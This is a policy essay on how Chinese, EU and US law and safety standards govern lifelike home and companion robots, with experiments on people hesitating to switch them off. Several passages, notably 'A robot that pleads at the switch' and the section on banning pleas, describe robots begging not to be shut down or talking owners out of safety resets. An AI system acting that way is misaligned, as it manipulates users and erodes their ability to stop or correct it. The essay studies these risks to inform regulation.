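Under Article 2, the Measures cover services that use AI to imitate the personality traits, thinking and communication style of a natural person and that offer the public in China continuing emotional interaction, such as care, companionship or support. The interaction can be through text, images, sound, video or similar means. The Measures exclude customer service, factual question-answering, work assistants, education and scientific research if they involve no continuing emotional interaction.

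The same home robot could therefore fall inside or outside the rules depending on how it talks. It offers no emotional interaction if it only announces that the dishwasher is full, but it probably does if it remembers that its owner had a bad day, asks about it the next morning and keeps doing so for months. A robot dog that barks and whimpers is likely to fall outside the rules, however attached its owner becomes, because it does not imitate a natural person.

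The Measures do not mention robots, and a change from the draft leaves some doubt about whether they apply to robots at all. The draft that the internet regulator published for comment (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) covered "products or services", while the final text covers only services. That might exclude a robot sold once with all its software on board, but it is less likely to exclude one whose maker keeps running the AI that generates its conversation.

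Chinese lawyers apply the Measures to robots. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the law firm Han Kun, advises companies that one product may fall under several sets of rules. Its example is a care robot for old people with a realistic face, which combines emotional conversation, a humanlike identity and physical movement. In interviews in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法》施行 “机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (卢, 2026), legal scholars discuss companion robots under the Measures, though one adds that such robots still need more detailed standards. The most natural reading is that the Measures cover a robot's emotional conversation and leave its body to other rules.

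The Measures also leave unclear who has to comply. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise this and the loose definitions of the main concepts, and propose different duties for direct and indirect providers. This is a practical problem for robots, because one company may build the body while another supplies the conversational AI model.

The fines are small. Where no other law sets a penalty, a company that refuses to correct a breach, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), less than the price of one U1 Lite. The maximum is 200,000 yuan if the breach endangers life or health and causes harm. The authorities can also order the company to stop the service, which would cost a business like UBTECH far more. Latham & Watkins, in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), considers it unlikely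 that the Measures apply to providers based abroad, because the text does not mention them.

### Disclosing that it is a machine

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. In June the European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that postponed other parts of the Act. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the package mainly gained time. *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the delay concerns penalties for high-risk systems and that Article 50 is in effect.

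The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list humanoid robots, AI companions and robotic pets among the systems covered by the EU's AI Act. Users must be told that they are dealing with AI no later than their first interaction, and one prominent notice is usually enough. The Commission thinks companions, and systems that interact with children or old people, are likely to need periodic reminders. The system must also disclose that it is AI when asked. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

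A sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough disclosure, and neither is a machine-readable mark that users can't perceive as they interact with the system. The robot bar code imagined in the EPSRC principles would therefore probably fail as the only form of disclosure.

European law does not require a notice that a system is AI if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. According to the guidelines, visible mechanical parts make it more obvious, while close imitation of a living thing makes it less so. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, gives a dancing robot with visible mechanical parts as an obvious case. A robot pet that looks and behaves very much like a real animal needs a notice. The law therefore takes some account of how alive a robot looks, but a maker that hides the motors under fur only has to add a notice.

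A plain design may not exempt the maker from the announcement. The Commission rules out the exception for systems open to the general public if the likely users include children, old people or others who would find the machine's nature less obvious. On that reading, a bare steel robot sold to families needs the same announcement as a furry one. This is hard to reconcile with the Slovenian example if children are watching the dance.

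The notice also has to disclose only that the machine is an AI system, so a robot could give it, claim to be afraid of the dark, and still comply with Article 50. The Commission hopes disclosure will help prevent overreliance on AI, one of the concerns behind the safety argument. But participants in Holbrook's drone simulation knew they were working with a robot and still gave way in most disagreements.

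China requires a similar notice. Article 18 of the Measures requires providers to make clear to users that they are interacting with an AI service and not a person. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, providers must use a pop-up window or something equally prominent to repeat that the content comes from AI. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies, expected, based on the draft, that providers would also have to follow GB 45438-2025, China's mandatory standard for labelling AI content.

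Article 18 also requires services to remind users, after every two hours of continuous use, to watch the time. Latham & Watkins list this reminder among the measures for users who seem dependent, but the translated article applies it to anyone who uses the service continuously. The rule suits an app better than a robot. A home robot may spend all day in the same room as its owner but talk to her for only five minutes of every hour, and the Measures do not specify whether that counts as continuous use.

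段 and colleagues expect people who know they are talking to a machine to be much less likely to become emotionally dependent on it. That may be true of someone who would otherwise have believed she was talking to a person, but it is doubtful for the owner of a home robot, who already knew she was buying a machine.

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reviews twelve US state laws, all of which require disclosure that the user is communicating with AI. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Most cover only bots that have humanlike features and sustain a relationship over several interactions, but those in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation through text, audio or video. Washington's law goes furthest on disclosure, requiring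 providers to prevent a chatbot from claiming to be human to any user, adult or child.

These laws are about chatbots, but they may also apply to a talking robot that contains one. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, covers AI systems that converse in natural language, can meet a person's social needs and can sustain a relationship. It exempts a stand-alone voice-controlled speaker only if it neither sustains a relationship nor produces output likely to stir the user's emotions. A robot that jokes, remembers and expresses sympathy would probably not qualify for that exemption.

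For adults, SB 243 requires a notice only if a reasonable person might mistake the bot for a human, which is unlikely if it is a robot with a white plastic head and two camera eyes. If the operator knows the user is a child, it must disclose that the bot is AI. By default, it must also remind the child at least every three hours that the bot is not human and suggest a break.

### Manipulation and emotional dependence

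China's Measures require more than disclosure. Article 8 forbids providers to pander to users so much that they become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. It also forbids psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their own interests. Under Article 10, providers may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence.

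A ban on designing for certain goals is difficult to enforce, because a company can describe the same feature as a source of comfort or a way to keep customers. UBTECH's "proactive care engine" could be either. Providers must submit a safety assessment to the provincial internet regulator when they launch a service or add a humanlike feature, and the regulator reviews these assessments every year. Each assessment must cover users' ages and how long they use the service, which would give officials more reliable evidence than the company's stated intentions.

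Article 6 of the Measures encourages providers to extend humanlike services to caring for children and keeping old people company. But Article 14 forbids offering virtual relatives or virtual partners to anyone under 18, and providers need a guardian's consent before offering other humanlike services to a child under 14. The ban on virtual relatives matters for UBTECH's plan to donate robots that copy particular people. A robot that spoke to a child as her absent mother would be hard to distinguish from a virtual relative, even if her father had agreed to it.

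Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans harmful manipulation and deception, as well as the harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities. These are two of the nine banned practices listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Both bans took effect in February 2025, and the Omnibus did not delay them.

The bans on manipulation and exploitation apply only under demanding conditions. The first covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The second covers taking advantage of someone's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour. Both require that the practice cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A robot that charms its owner into renewing her subscription may not do enough harm to count, though one that talks her out of resetting a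 dangerous arm comes closer. The fines are large enough to deter, with a maximum for big companies of €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

American states mostly reserve this kind of protection for children. Tobey and colleagues found that ten of the twelve laws impose extra duties when the user is a minor. These duties generally include reasonable measures against emotional manipulation and against rewards that keep the child engaged. Connecticut's law forbids offering minors a companion bot if the provider could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions.

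California and New York have since gone further. In September 2026 California enacted laws that include limits on children's chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). In October New York's governor signed a law, effective 1 January, that bars companion chatbots from suggesting to anyone under 18 that they are real people with emotions, opinions or an actual relationship with the child (ABC News, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The law also forbids flattery and encouraging secrecy. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst, said that several of the categories are broad or undefined, which makes it hard to tell where ordinary responsiveness ends and illegal behaviour begins.

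Adults may have to rely on older law. 段 and colleagues describe a Florida case in which the chatbot company Character.AI argued that free-speech rights protected its product's output. At an early stage, the court declined to accept that argument and let product liability claims about the app's design proceed. If a robot's behaviour persuaded someone to keep using a dangerous arm, an injured person could try a similar claim. The ruling is a modest precedent, because it only let the case go ahead.

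### Being able to stop the robot

Article 19, the Chinese provision closest to the safety argument, requires providers to give users an easy way to leave the service. When a user asks to leave, through an on-screen control, a voice command, a keyword or similar means, the provider must stop promptly and must not obstruct the user by continuing the interaction. Article 16 gives users the option to copy and delete their past conversations. An owner who could copy two years of conversation before a factory reset would lose less in the reset, provided that the robot could read the copy afterwards.

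An emergency stop is meant to stop a moving part, such as a robot's arm, which is different from leaving a conversation. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires that a person be able to stop the machine with a single action. The control must be available at all times and override every other function, and releasing it must not restart the machine. EU machinery law requires an emergency stop on most machines, except where one would not reduce the risk. But some household appliances come under separate electrical-safety rules, so whether a robot must have an emergency stop can depend on its legal category.

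A good emergency stop would prevent the trouble that people had with Nao's button in Horstmann's experiment, but a plainer face would not. However, the family's robot would still have a faulty arm when someone turned it back on, and the standard does not cover a factory reset that the owner can postpone.

ISO 13482, first published in 2014, is the standard for personal-care robots. It covers mobile servant robots, robots that support a person's movements, and robots that carry a person. The family's robot fits the first category well. Makers who follow the standard have to assess hazards such as collisions and provide ways to stop their robots.

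Humanoids complicate all such rules, because a robot that balances on two legs falls over when its power is cut. Even a fairly light one like Neo could hurt a child if it fell on her. Work on ISO 25785-1 addresses industrial robots that have to balance actively. One solution is for the robot to sit or kneel before its motors switch off, which could be safer and also less upsetting to watch. The way a robot goes down may affect the people watching, as the limp industrial arm did in Oberlender and Erel's study.

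China published a standards system for humanoids and embodied AI in 2026. According to 段 and colleagues, it covers components, whole machines, safety and ethics, and responds to physical risks such as collisions and to the need for emergency stops. In 卢, law professor Zhang Li recommends that companies design companion robots with a physical emergency stop.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system can interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure, and that they can remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. It addresses overtrust more directly than anything in Article 50, but it is not yet in effect because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. It would also cover a home robot only if the robot counted as high-risk. The European Commission gives robot-assisted surgery as an example of a product whose AI safety components are high-risk,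 and a robot that tidies a living room does not clearly belong in that category.

### How alive a robot may look

China's Measures do not restrict lifelike appearance. According to 段 and colleagues, they target algorithms that simulate human feelings to manipulate people, not humanlike form or emotional expression in itself. The lawyers suggest that users can project more emotion onto a text or voice service with no body than onto a robot, because they imagine the rest, while most current robots are visibly unlike people. The campaign for GPT-4o fits that view. The lawyers expect the risks to accumulate when a robot is highly realistic and has the likeness of a particular person.

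Zhang takes a stricter line and thinks companies must not use humanlike design to deliberately blur the boundary between person and machine. But he presents this as an ethical minimum, and no article of the Measures contains such a rule. A separate Chinese draft, on digital avatars, would require a person's consent before anyone used their sensitive personal information to model them. This would restrict whose face a company can copy, but not how real the face looks.

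One European rule may encourage some lifelike behaviour. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires makers of machines with self-evolving behaviour, where relevant, to adapt them so that they respond to people appropriately and communicate what they are about to do. Its examples of responses include words, gestures, facial expressions and body movements. A maker could comply with something as plain as the ring of light on Boston Dynamics' Atlas, but the regulation does not discourage giving a machine a face.

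BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots first published in 2016, gives the clearest advice against lifelike design. It lists unnecessary anthropomorphism as an ethical hazard, alongside deception and addiction to robots, and advises designers to use human features only for limited, well-defined and socially accepted purposes. The guide does not rule out lifelike robots, since a companion robot's face could meet that standard if people accept companionship as a purpose.

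IEEE 7014, a standard published in 2024 by an international engineering association, sets out ethical considerations and practices for developers of systems with emulated empathy, meaning systems that detect, respond to or simulate emotions. It would cover a home robot that adopts a sympathetic voice when its owner cries, whatever the robot looked like.

Most standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory, but a maker may follow one to show it has met a legal safety duty.

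| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13850 | Emergency stops | Voluntary, but useful for meeting legal duties |
| ISO 13482 | Personal-care robots | Voluntary, but useful for meeting legal duties |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that balance actively | In development |
| China's 2026 system | Humanoids and embodied AI | A framework; individual standards may be voluntary or mandatory |
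| BS 8611 | Ethical hazards of robots | Voluntary guidance |
| IEEE 7014 | Emulated empathy | Voluntary |

### A robot that pleads at the switch

Suppose a healthy adult has talked to her companion robot every day for two years. When she reaches for its off switch, it says it is afraid of the dark, as the Nao robot did in the laboratory.

In China, whether a robot may beg a user not to switch it off depends partly on when it begs. Article 19 forbids providers from obstructing a user's exit by carrying on the interaction, which covers a robot that begs instead of stopping after the user has said "switch off". Pressing the power button should count as well, since the article's list of ways to leave is open-ended. If the robot speaks when it merely detects the user's hand approaching the button, the company could argue that the user has not yet asked for anything. In the laboratory, Nao pleaded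 before people had pressed the button, so a company whose robot did the same could still have a defence under Article 19.

The company would have a weaker defence if the robot were dangerous. Talking an owner out of a safety reset looks like the manipulation that Article 8 forbids, because it would lead her to make an unreasonable decision against her own interests. The company could reply that nobody intended to manipulate her, but it is uncertain how the authorities would treat that excuse.

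In the EU, the robot could plead with the user as long as she knew it was AI. Article 5 of the AI Act would apply only if the plea was a purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique, distorted her decision and was likely to cause significant harm. A plea from a soft robot that cannot hurt anyone would almost certainly be legal. A plea against resetting a dangerous arm might be illegal, especially if the company knew about the fault and still let the robot plead. EU product-safety law also requires recall notices to avoid wording that plays down the risk, but that rule governs the maker's message and does not clearly extend to a robot that contradicts it.

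California's SB 243 has no rule against a robot pleading with an adult not to switch it off. If the robot pleaded with a ten-year-old, New York's new law could apply from January, because the robot would be suggesting to a child that it has emotions. But a company might argue that a robot that openly calls itself a robot is not posing as a real person with emotions. It is unclear from the news reports which reading is correct.

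The emergency-stop standard does not cover what a robot says, so a robot may beg provided that one press of the emergency stop halts it immediately. BS 8611 and IEEE 7014 both give designers reasons to delete such a plea, but ignoring these standards carries no penalty in itself.

All of these rules would allow the robot to say that a reset takes four minutes and erases its memory, if that is true. They would do much less to stop a robot dog from whimpering when its owner reaches for the switch. The dog does not imitate a natural person, so China's Measures probably don't cover it, and it does not converse, so it is not a chatbot under California's law. In the EU, the dog's maker would only have to tell the owner that it was AI, unless the whimper was manipulative enough to cause significant harm.

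## Which limits would help, and what they would cost

A maker can obey every current law and still sell a home robot that people find hard to switch off. It could make the robot easier to switch off by removing its humanlike voice, realistic face, expressive movement or pleas to stay on. Some of these changes would probably help much more than others, and each would take something away from owners whose robots work well.

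### No pleas and no claims of fear

A ban on pleas has the best evidence behind it. In the experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, 30.2 per cent of people left Nao on when it begged, compared with 2.4 per cent when it stayed silent. Suppose that 1,000 owners are asked to reset a robot with a defective arm, and that they behave exactly as those students did. Then 302 would leave the fault in place if the robot pleaded, compared with 24 if it said nothing. If the fault injures someone in one household in a hundred over the following month, as in the invented example of the home robot, the plea would lead to nearly three more injuries among the additional 278 households.

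The calculation illustrates what an effect of that size would mean, but it isn't a forecast of what owners would do. The students had known Nao for about ten minutes and could leave it on without endangering anyone. The numbers are also small. Only one person who heard no plea left Nao on, so one different decision could have changed the estimate from 24 owners to none or to 48.

The table shows how the result changes if the plea has only part of its effect on owners who have received a safety notice, assuming that 24 owners would ignore the notice even without the plea.

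| Share of the laboratory effect that survives | Robots not reset | Number due to the plea | Extra injuries in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 302 | 278 | 2.8 |
| A quarter | 94 | 70 | 0.7 |
| A tenth | 52 | 28 | 0.3 |

Even the last row could justify a ban, because owners would lose little. A toy that complains about bedtime might become duller, but a robot can cook, carry things or keep someone company without sounding frightened.

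A ban on robots appealing to their own feelings when someone tries to switch them off should still allow warnings about what will happen to people or property. For example, a robot steadying an old man as he gets out of a chair should say so if someone reaches for the switch.

That distinction leaves a loophole. "I will forget Mia's first steps" may be a true statement about a factory reset, and a parent could find it harder to ignore than a robot saying it is afraid of the dark. A regulator could close much of this loophole by requiring the robot to use short, fixed wording whenever someone tries to stop or reset it. Fixed wording would also prevent a language model from generating a plea that nobody at the company wrote. The rule would need to cover whimpers and cowering too, or makers could replace the words with noises and gestures.

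### A voice that sounds like a machine

In *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan propose making every talking AI and robot sound artificial by passing its voice through a ring modulator. This device multiplies the voice by a steady tone, which splits each frequency in the voice into two, one higher and one lower. With a 30-hertz tone, for example, a 200-hertz component becomes a pair at 170 and 230 hertz. The overtones no longer line up as they do in a human voice, which makes the speech sound slightly metallic.

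They suggest a tone of between 30 and 80 hertz and an effect strength of at least 20 per cent. The method needs little computing power and works in real time, and they say it leaves speech intelligible. Listeners should recognise it at once, because film and television used it for decades to make actors sound like robots. The Daleks in *Doctor Who* spoke through a ring modulator set to about 30 hertz.

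Schneier and Raghavan propose a robotic voice to help people who can't tell whether they are talking to a human. The owner of a home robot already knows it is a machine, so the voice would improve safety only if it made her more willing to stop the robot or less ready to believe what the robot says.

A recent experiment suggests that it might not change what she believes. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people read descriptions of patients' symptoms and chose one of three diagnoses. An AI voice then agreed or disagreed, and they chose again. One voice was warm and expressive, with audible breaths and the German equivalent of "um", while the other was flat, lower and slightly slower. Each participant heard both voices, and the content of the advice was the same.

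When the AI disagreed, people changed their diagnosis 45.7 per cent of the time. The researchers found no significant difference between the voices in how often people changed their minds, how confident they felt or how long they took. The data make a large difference in confidence or time unlikely, but the estimate for changed diagnoses is too imprecise to rule one out. Listeners rated both voices as fairly artificial, and neither came from a ring modulator or a robot, so a stronger contrast might still matter.

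People found the machine-like voice less pleasant, less trustworthy and less intelligible. Although they trusted it less, they were no less likely to follow its advice. Lower intelligibility could be dangerous if a robot has to warn an owner with poor hearing that its grip is faulty. Schneier and Raghavan's method may avoid that problem, but someone should test it with older listeners first. A reader who commented on their essay called such voices "grating".

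People may also respond socially to a voice that sounds robotic. *Disclosure By Design* (2026), a paper on how AI systems reveal what they are, cites research in which even crude synthetic voices led people to perceive a personality and follow rules of politeness. It adds that speech gives a stronger impression of personhood than text does, even when listeners know the speech is artificial. Replacing speech with text might therefore do more than making the speech metallic, though people in the drone simulation often gave way to a machine that used only text.

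Schneier and Raghavan accept that scammers will ignore their proposal. A robot maker could get round it more easily, by adding the metallic sound and keeping every affectionate line in the script. The Daleks' voices were put through a ring modulator and still sounded furious and terrified. The proposal could do a lot of good on the telephone, where people need to know whether the caller is a machine, but there is little reason to expect it to make people reset a robot sooner.

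### No realistic human face

Banning realistic faces would probably improve safety only slightly. In an experiment by Hromatko and colleagues, a robot's face did not significantly affect whether people said they would switch it off, although no switch-off study has tested a realistic face that moves.

Most makers already avoid realism, so they would lose little from a limit on it. UBTECH would lose much of the U1's selling point, and some older users would lose a humanlike look they prefer.

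A regulator would also need a definition of "realistic". It could ask a panel to judge how human each face looks, as Hromatko and colleagues did, and reject any face that too many panelists mistook for real. But a maker could pass that test with an anime face or a puppy's face, and people may feel at least as much for those. The maker could also sell a faceless robot and let another company sell the mask.

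A ban therefore makes more sense as protection against deception. It would stop a company from giving a child a convincing copy of her absent mother, even if no one needed to switch the copy off.

### Less expressive movement

Limits on movement are harder to assess because some expressive movements show people what a robot is about to do. Researchers call motion predictable if it matches what people expect once they know the robot's goal, and legible if people can work out the goal from the first part of the movement.

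Suppose a robot arm is reaching for the left of two cups that are close together. The predictable path is a straight line, but for the first half of the movement an onlooker can't tell which cup the arm will take. A legible path swings out to the left early on, which makes the choice obvious. A predictable path maximises P(path | goal), the probability of the path given the goal, while a legible one maximises P(goal | path), the probability of the goal given the path so far. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) notes that exaggerating a movement can make its goal clearer but its path less expected.

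Legible motion, which shows people what a robot intends to do, can help those who share a space with it. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had people walk up and down a hallway while a plain wheeled robot came the other way. In the first study, 45 participants moved more smoothly and found the encounter less demanding when the robot's path showed which side it would pass on than when it showed where the robot was going. In the second study, also with 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted participants move smoothly, although their ratings did not consistently reflect this.

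To do this, the robot only had to move to one side early enough, and it needed no face or personality. A rule against lifelike movement could easily allow such a movement. Body language is a harder case, because a robot's bow to let someone pass is both informative and lifelike.

*Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) compared body language with plainer signals. The researchers showed 210 people short videos of Spot, a four-legged robot, and asked what it would do next. With no signal, people answered correctly about 14 per cent of the time. Body language, such as leaning into a turn or crouching to give way, raised this to 44 per cent. Lights raised it to 58 per cent, spoken phrases to 82 per cent and written phrases to 88 per cent.

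Removing expressive movement without replacing it could therefore leave people much worse at anticipating a robot, but plain signals can more than make up for the loss. People were also slightly less confident in their answers when they saw body language than when they saw no signal at all. Cohen and colleagues warn that words and lights may work better in videos than in practice. On a noisy street someone may not hear a phrase, and a person behind the robot can't read its screen. They also hadn't optimised the body language, so an improved version might work better.

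Lifelike features can also confuse people. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* gives the example of a humanoid that looks at one person while reaching towards another. If a robot's eyes make someone expect to be handed a hot drink while its arm is doing something else, removing the eyes could make the robot easier to understand.

It is less clear that legible movement helps people override a robot. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm as it placed coloured shapes in matching holes 64 times. When they thought it was about to make a mistake, they could take hold of it and push it to the right place. The arm's movements were legible, predictable or misleading, and it would have succeeded without help in either 75 or 25 per cent of its attempts.

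The researchers expected legible movement to lead to earlier and more accurate corrections, but found no evidence of this. With only ten people in each version of the experiment, they could easily have missed a modest benefit. The arm's competence mattered more, in a way they had not predicted. People failed to make 11.3 per cent of the necessary corrections when supervising the poor arm but only 2.8 per cent with the good one, and they also intervened earlier with the good one.

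Wang and colleagues suggest that people held a capable robot to a high standard and gave a clumsy one the benefit of the doubt. People missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, which counts against another possible explanation, that they got tired because the clumsy robot needed help three times as often. If the researchers are right, an owner used to a clumsy robot may tolerate a dangerous fault for longer, and making the robot look less alive would not change that.

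A limit on expressive movement should therefore apply only to movements that give people no useful information. Makers could evade it by claiming that every tilt of the head signals something. A company could check such a claim fairly with Cohen and colleagues' method, by showing people the movement and asking what the robot will do next. If the tilt doesn't help them answer, the limit should apply to it.

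### A gentle shutdown that seems more alive

Even a plain robot moves when someone switches it off, if only because it collapses. Oberlender and Erel tested whether it matters how a robot moves as it shuts down. Each of their 40 student participants spent about two minutes sorting long screws from short ones in front of a seven-jointed industrial arm. A hidden operator made the arm nod in greeting, scan the screws from side to side and lean in as if interested. The researcher then asked the participant to press the off switch "to prevent overheating".

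For 20 people, the motors all cut out at once and the arm went limp, as robots usually do. For the other 20, the arm folded slowly inwards before the motors cut out, a movement an animator had helped design to look like falling asleep. The researchers then gave participants questionnaires and asked them to describe what had happened.

All 40 people described the shutdown in terms that suit a living thing. After the abrupt stop, 17 of 20 used negative words, mostly about death, such as "lifeless" and "dying". After the gentle one, 17 of 20 used neutral words, such as "resting" or "going to sleep". The other three used negative words, though the one Oberlender and Erel quote thought the arm had broken down rather than died.

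| | Abrupt stop | Gentle fold |
|---|---|---|
| People who used negative words | 17 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Perceived animacy (1 to 5) | 2.68 | 3.09 |
| Likeability (1 to 5) | 3.49 | 3.84 |
| Perceived intelligence (1 to 5) | 3.05 | 3.61 |

The gentle fold made switching the arm off easier to bear, but it also made the arm seem more alive, likeable and intelligent. A designer who wants owners to feel comfortable pressing the button would choose it anyway. The collapse might be chosen by a designer who wants owners to see a machine, though most people saw it as a death.

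The difference in words is large enough to be convincing even with 40 people, but the difference in animacy is less certain. The paper reports a p value below .01, but its test statistic corresponds to about .02 on the usual two-sided test. The gentle arm also moved more before it stopped, which could raise its scores on items such as stagnant/lively without making anyone think it was alive.

Oberlender and Erel did not measure hesitation or willingness to stop the arm. People saw how it collapsed only after they pressed the switch, so the collapse could not have delayed that first press. It might affect the next one, since someone who found it "tragic" may not want to see it again, but nobody has tested this, and repetition could equally make it seem ordinary. The arm looked plain, but it had been nodding and following people's work. Without a version that kept still beforehand, the experiment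 can't show how much those gestures contributed to people's reactions.

Some people who saw the gentle version did not mention sleep and said that the arm had returned to its place or its "home area". A maker might escape the dilemma by aiming for that impression, with a slow, even descent to a marked parking position and a light that shows the arm is parked. This would avoid the collapse without imitating an animal curling up. A follow-up experiment could easily test whether people would still rate the arm as more alive.

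The gentle version should be only for routine shutdowns. If an arm has closed on someone's hand, folding slowly inwards could drag the hand with it, so the emergency stop has to act at once, however upsetting it looks.

### What people in care would lose

Lifelike robots may do the most good for people with dementia and autistic children. The best-known example is PARO, a robot seal with white fur and large eyes that moves and makes sounds when someone strokes it. Moyle and colleagues (2017) ran a trial of PARO with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. Some residents had regular sessions with a working PARO, some had a PARO with its robotic features turned off, and the rest received their usual care.

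Residents looked at and talked to the working seal more than the disabled one. The working seal also did better than usual care on some measures of mood and agitation, but it beat the disabled seal only on engagement. The three groups did not differ on a standard agitation questionnaire.

A large randomised trial provides fairly good evidence of a modest benefit in dementia care. A soft toy that looks like a seal seems to provide a good part of that benefit. A ban on lifelike movement would mainly make residents somewhat less engaged, while a ban on fur and faces could take away the comfort that even the switched-off robot seal gave.

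The evidence on autism is weaker. Scassellati and colleagues (2018) placed a small social robot in the homes of 12 autistic children for a month, where it led daily games and modelled where to look during a conversation. The children became better at sharing attention with adults, even when the robot was not there. But the study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice, or from the daily time a parent spent playing along. The robot needed some way to show where it was looking, though not a realistic human face, so a rule against eyes or expressive movement could have made the therapy impossible.

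These benefits are a strong reason not to ban all lifelike robots, but only a weak reason not to limit powerful ones. A small robot seal is unlikely to injure anyone, but a robot that lifts patients out of bed could. Regulators could set stricter limits for robots above a certain weight or force. That would exempt most therapeutic robots, though it wouldn't address the objection that lifelike robots deceive people.

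### Cruelty to machines and to people

Some people worry that anyone who gets used to being cruel to a lifelike machine will become crueller to people. Kant argued similarly that a person who treats animals cruelly becomes hard in dealings with other people. Kate Darling, who studies robot ethics, has applied this reasoning to social robots. On this view, an owner who silences a begging robot every night may be learning to ignore begging.

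People do mistreat robots. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that repeated one of Stanley Milgram's obedience studies with a robot in place of the human victim. Every participant followed instructions up to the highest shock of 450 volts, compared with 40 per cent in the corresponding study with a human. Many felt compassion for the robot and were uncomfortable throughout. When another team put a Nao robot in a semi-public place, some passers-by were rude to it, while others were polite or concerned.

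None of this shows that the behaviour carries over to people. Oberlender and Erel write that bad encounters with robots may affect how people later treat others, but their experiment did not follow anyone beyond the laboratory. People who abuse animals are more likely to be violent towards humans, but the same temperament could cause both, and an animal really suffers. The direct evidence about robots is too thin to establish the effect or rule it out, particularly in young children, who may not see much difference between a robot and a pet.

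If cruelty to robots carries over to how people treat living things, plainer robots would help, because a child can't practise cruelty on a machine that seems to feel nothing. Banning robots from pleading would also help, because nobody would have to ignore a plea. The argument counts most against training people to switch off robots that keep begging. It also counts against plain design if lifelike robots teach children to be gentle, but that claim also depends on carry-over, and the evidence for it is equally thin.

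### Measures that leave appearance alone

A maker can also reduce the danger without changing how its robot looks, by making the robot easier to stop or by making the owner's decision matter less.

The simplest measure is a stop control that cuts power to the arm and silences the voice with one press, which would also end any plea. It would help only owners who use it. The control should be separate from the ordinary power button. On the Nao robot, a short press of that button produced a spoken status report and only a long press switched the robot off, which may be why so many of Horstmann's participants needed several attempts.

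Automatic protection requires no decision from the owner. An arm that senses unexpected resistance and lets go could prevent an injury before anyone had time to hesitate. For a known defect, the maker could send an update that keeps the arm from moving until the owner completes the reset. If the update reached 95 per cent of the robots in the example, only about 14 of the 278 owners who gave in to the plea would still have a dangerous arm. The update would also protect households that missed the email, which a plainer robot would not do.

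A remote lock could strand someone who relies on the robot to get out of bed, so the maker may need to disable only the faulty grip or send a replacement first. An attacker who gained control of the system could disable thousands of robots at once. The lock would also fail on any robot that, like some Moxies, no longer depended on its maker's servers. These are serious engineering problems, but makers can test reliability and security more easily than they can test an owner's feelings.

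A maker could also make the reset less painful by backing up the robot's memories, as Bryson suggested. The backup would have to leave out whatever caused the fault, and it would hold a lot of private information about the family.

Training is cheap but unproven. Őrsi and colleagues suggest teaching people who work with robots how the robots function, so that they will be less likely to attribute conscious intentions to them, but say this still needs testing. It may not work, because people often respond socially to machines even when they know they are machines. Practice may work better than explanation. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, people missed fewer necessary corrections as the session went on, though they were learning a task rather than overcoming pity. A maker could have owners stop and restart the robot during setup and once a month afterwards, so that a safety reset would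 not be their first time doing it.

Giving the user a clearly superior role has had disappointing results so far. In the Hungarian experiment, people who refused Nao's plea did so faster when given that role, but it did not significantly change how many people left the robot on.

A robot's role shapes what people expect of it. Pu, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Who's the Boss?*, held design sessions with 17 children aged six to nine, who thought that a robot teacher could act on its own but that a robot they were mentoring should defer to them. This is a reason to present a home robot as a helper rather than a tutor or guardian. But the children were describing how robots ought to behave, and such a small study can't show what a family would do when a robot objected.

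A deferential robot may even be more persuasive. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* cites one experiment in which people complied more with a robot that had no authority over them, and another in which they complied more with one that seemed to outrank the experimenter. Because these results conflict, a maker can't assume that owners will find a deferential robot easy to overrule.

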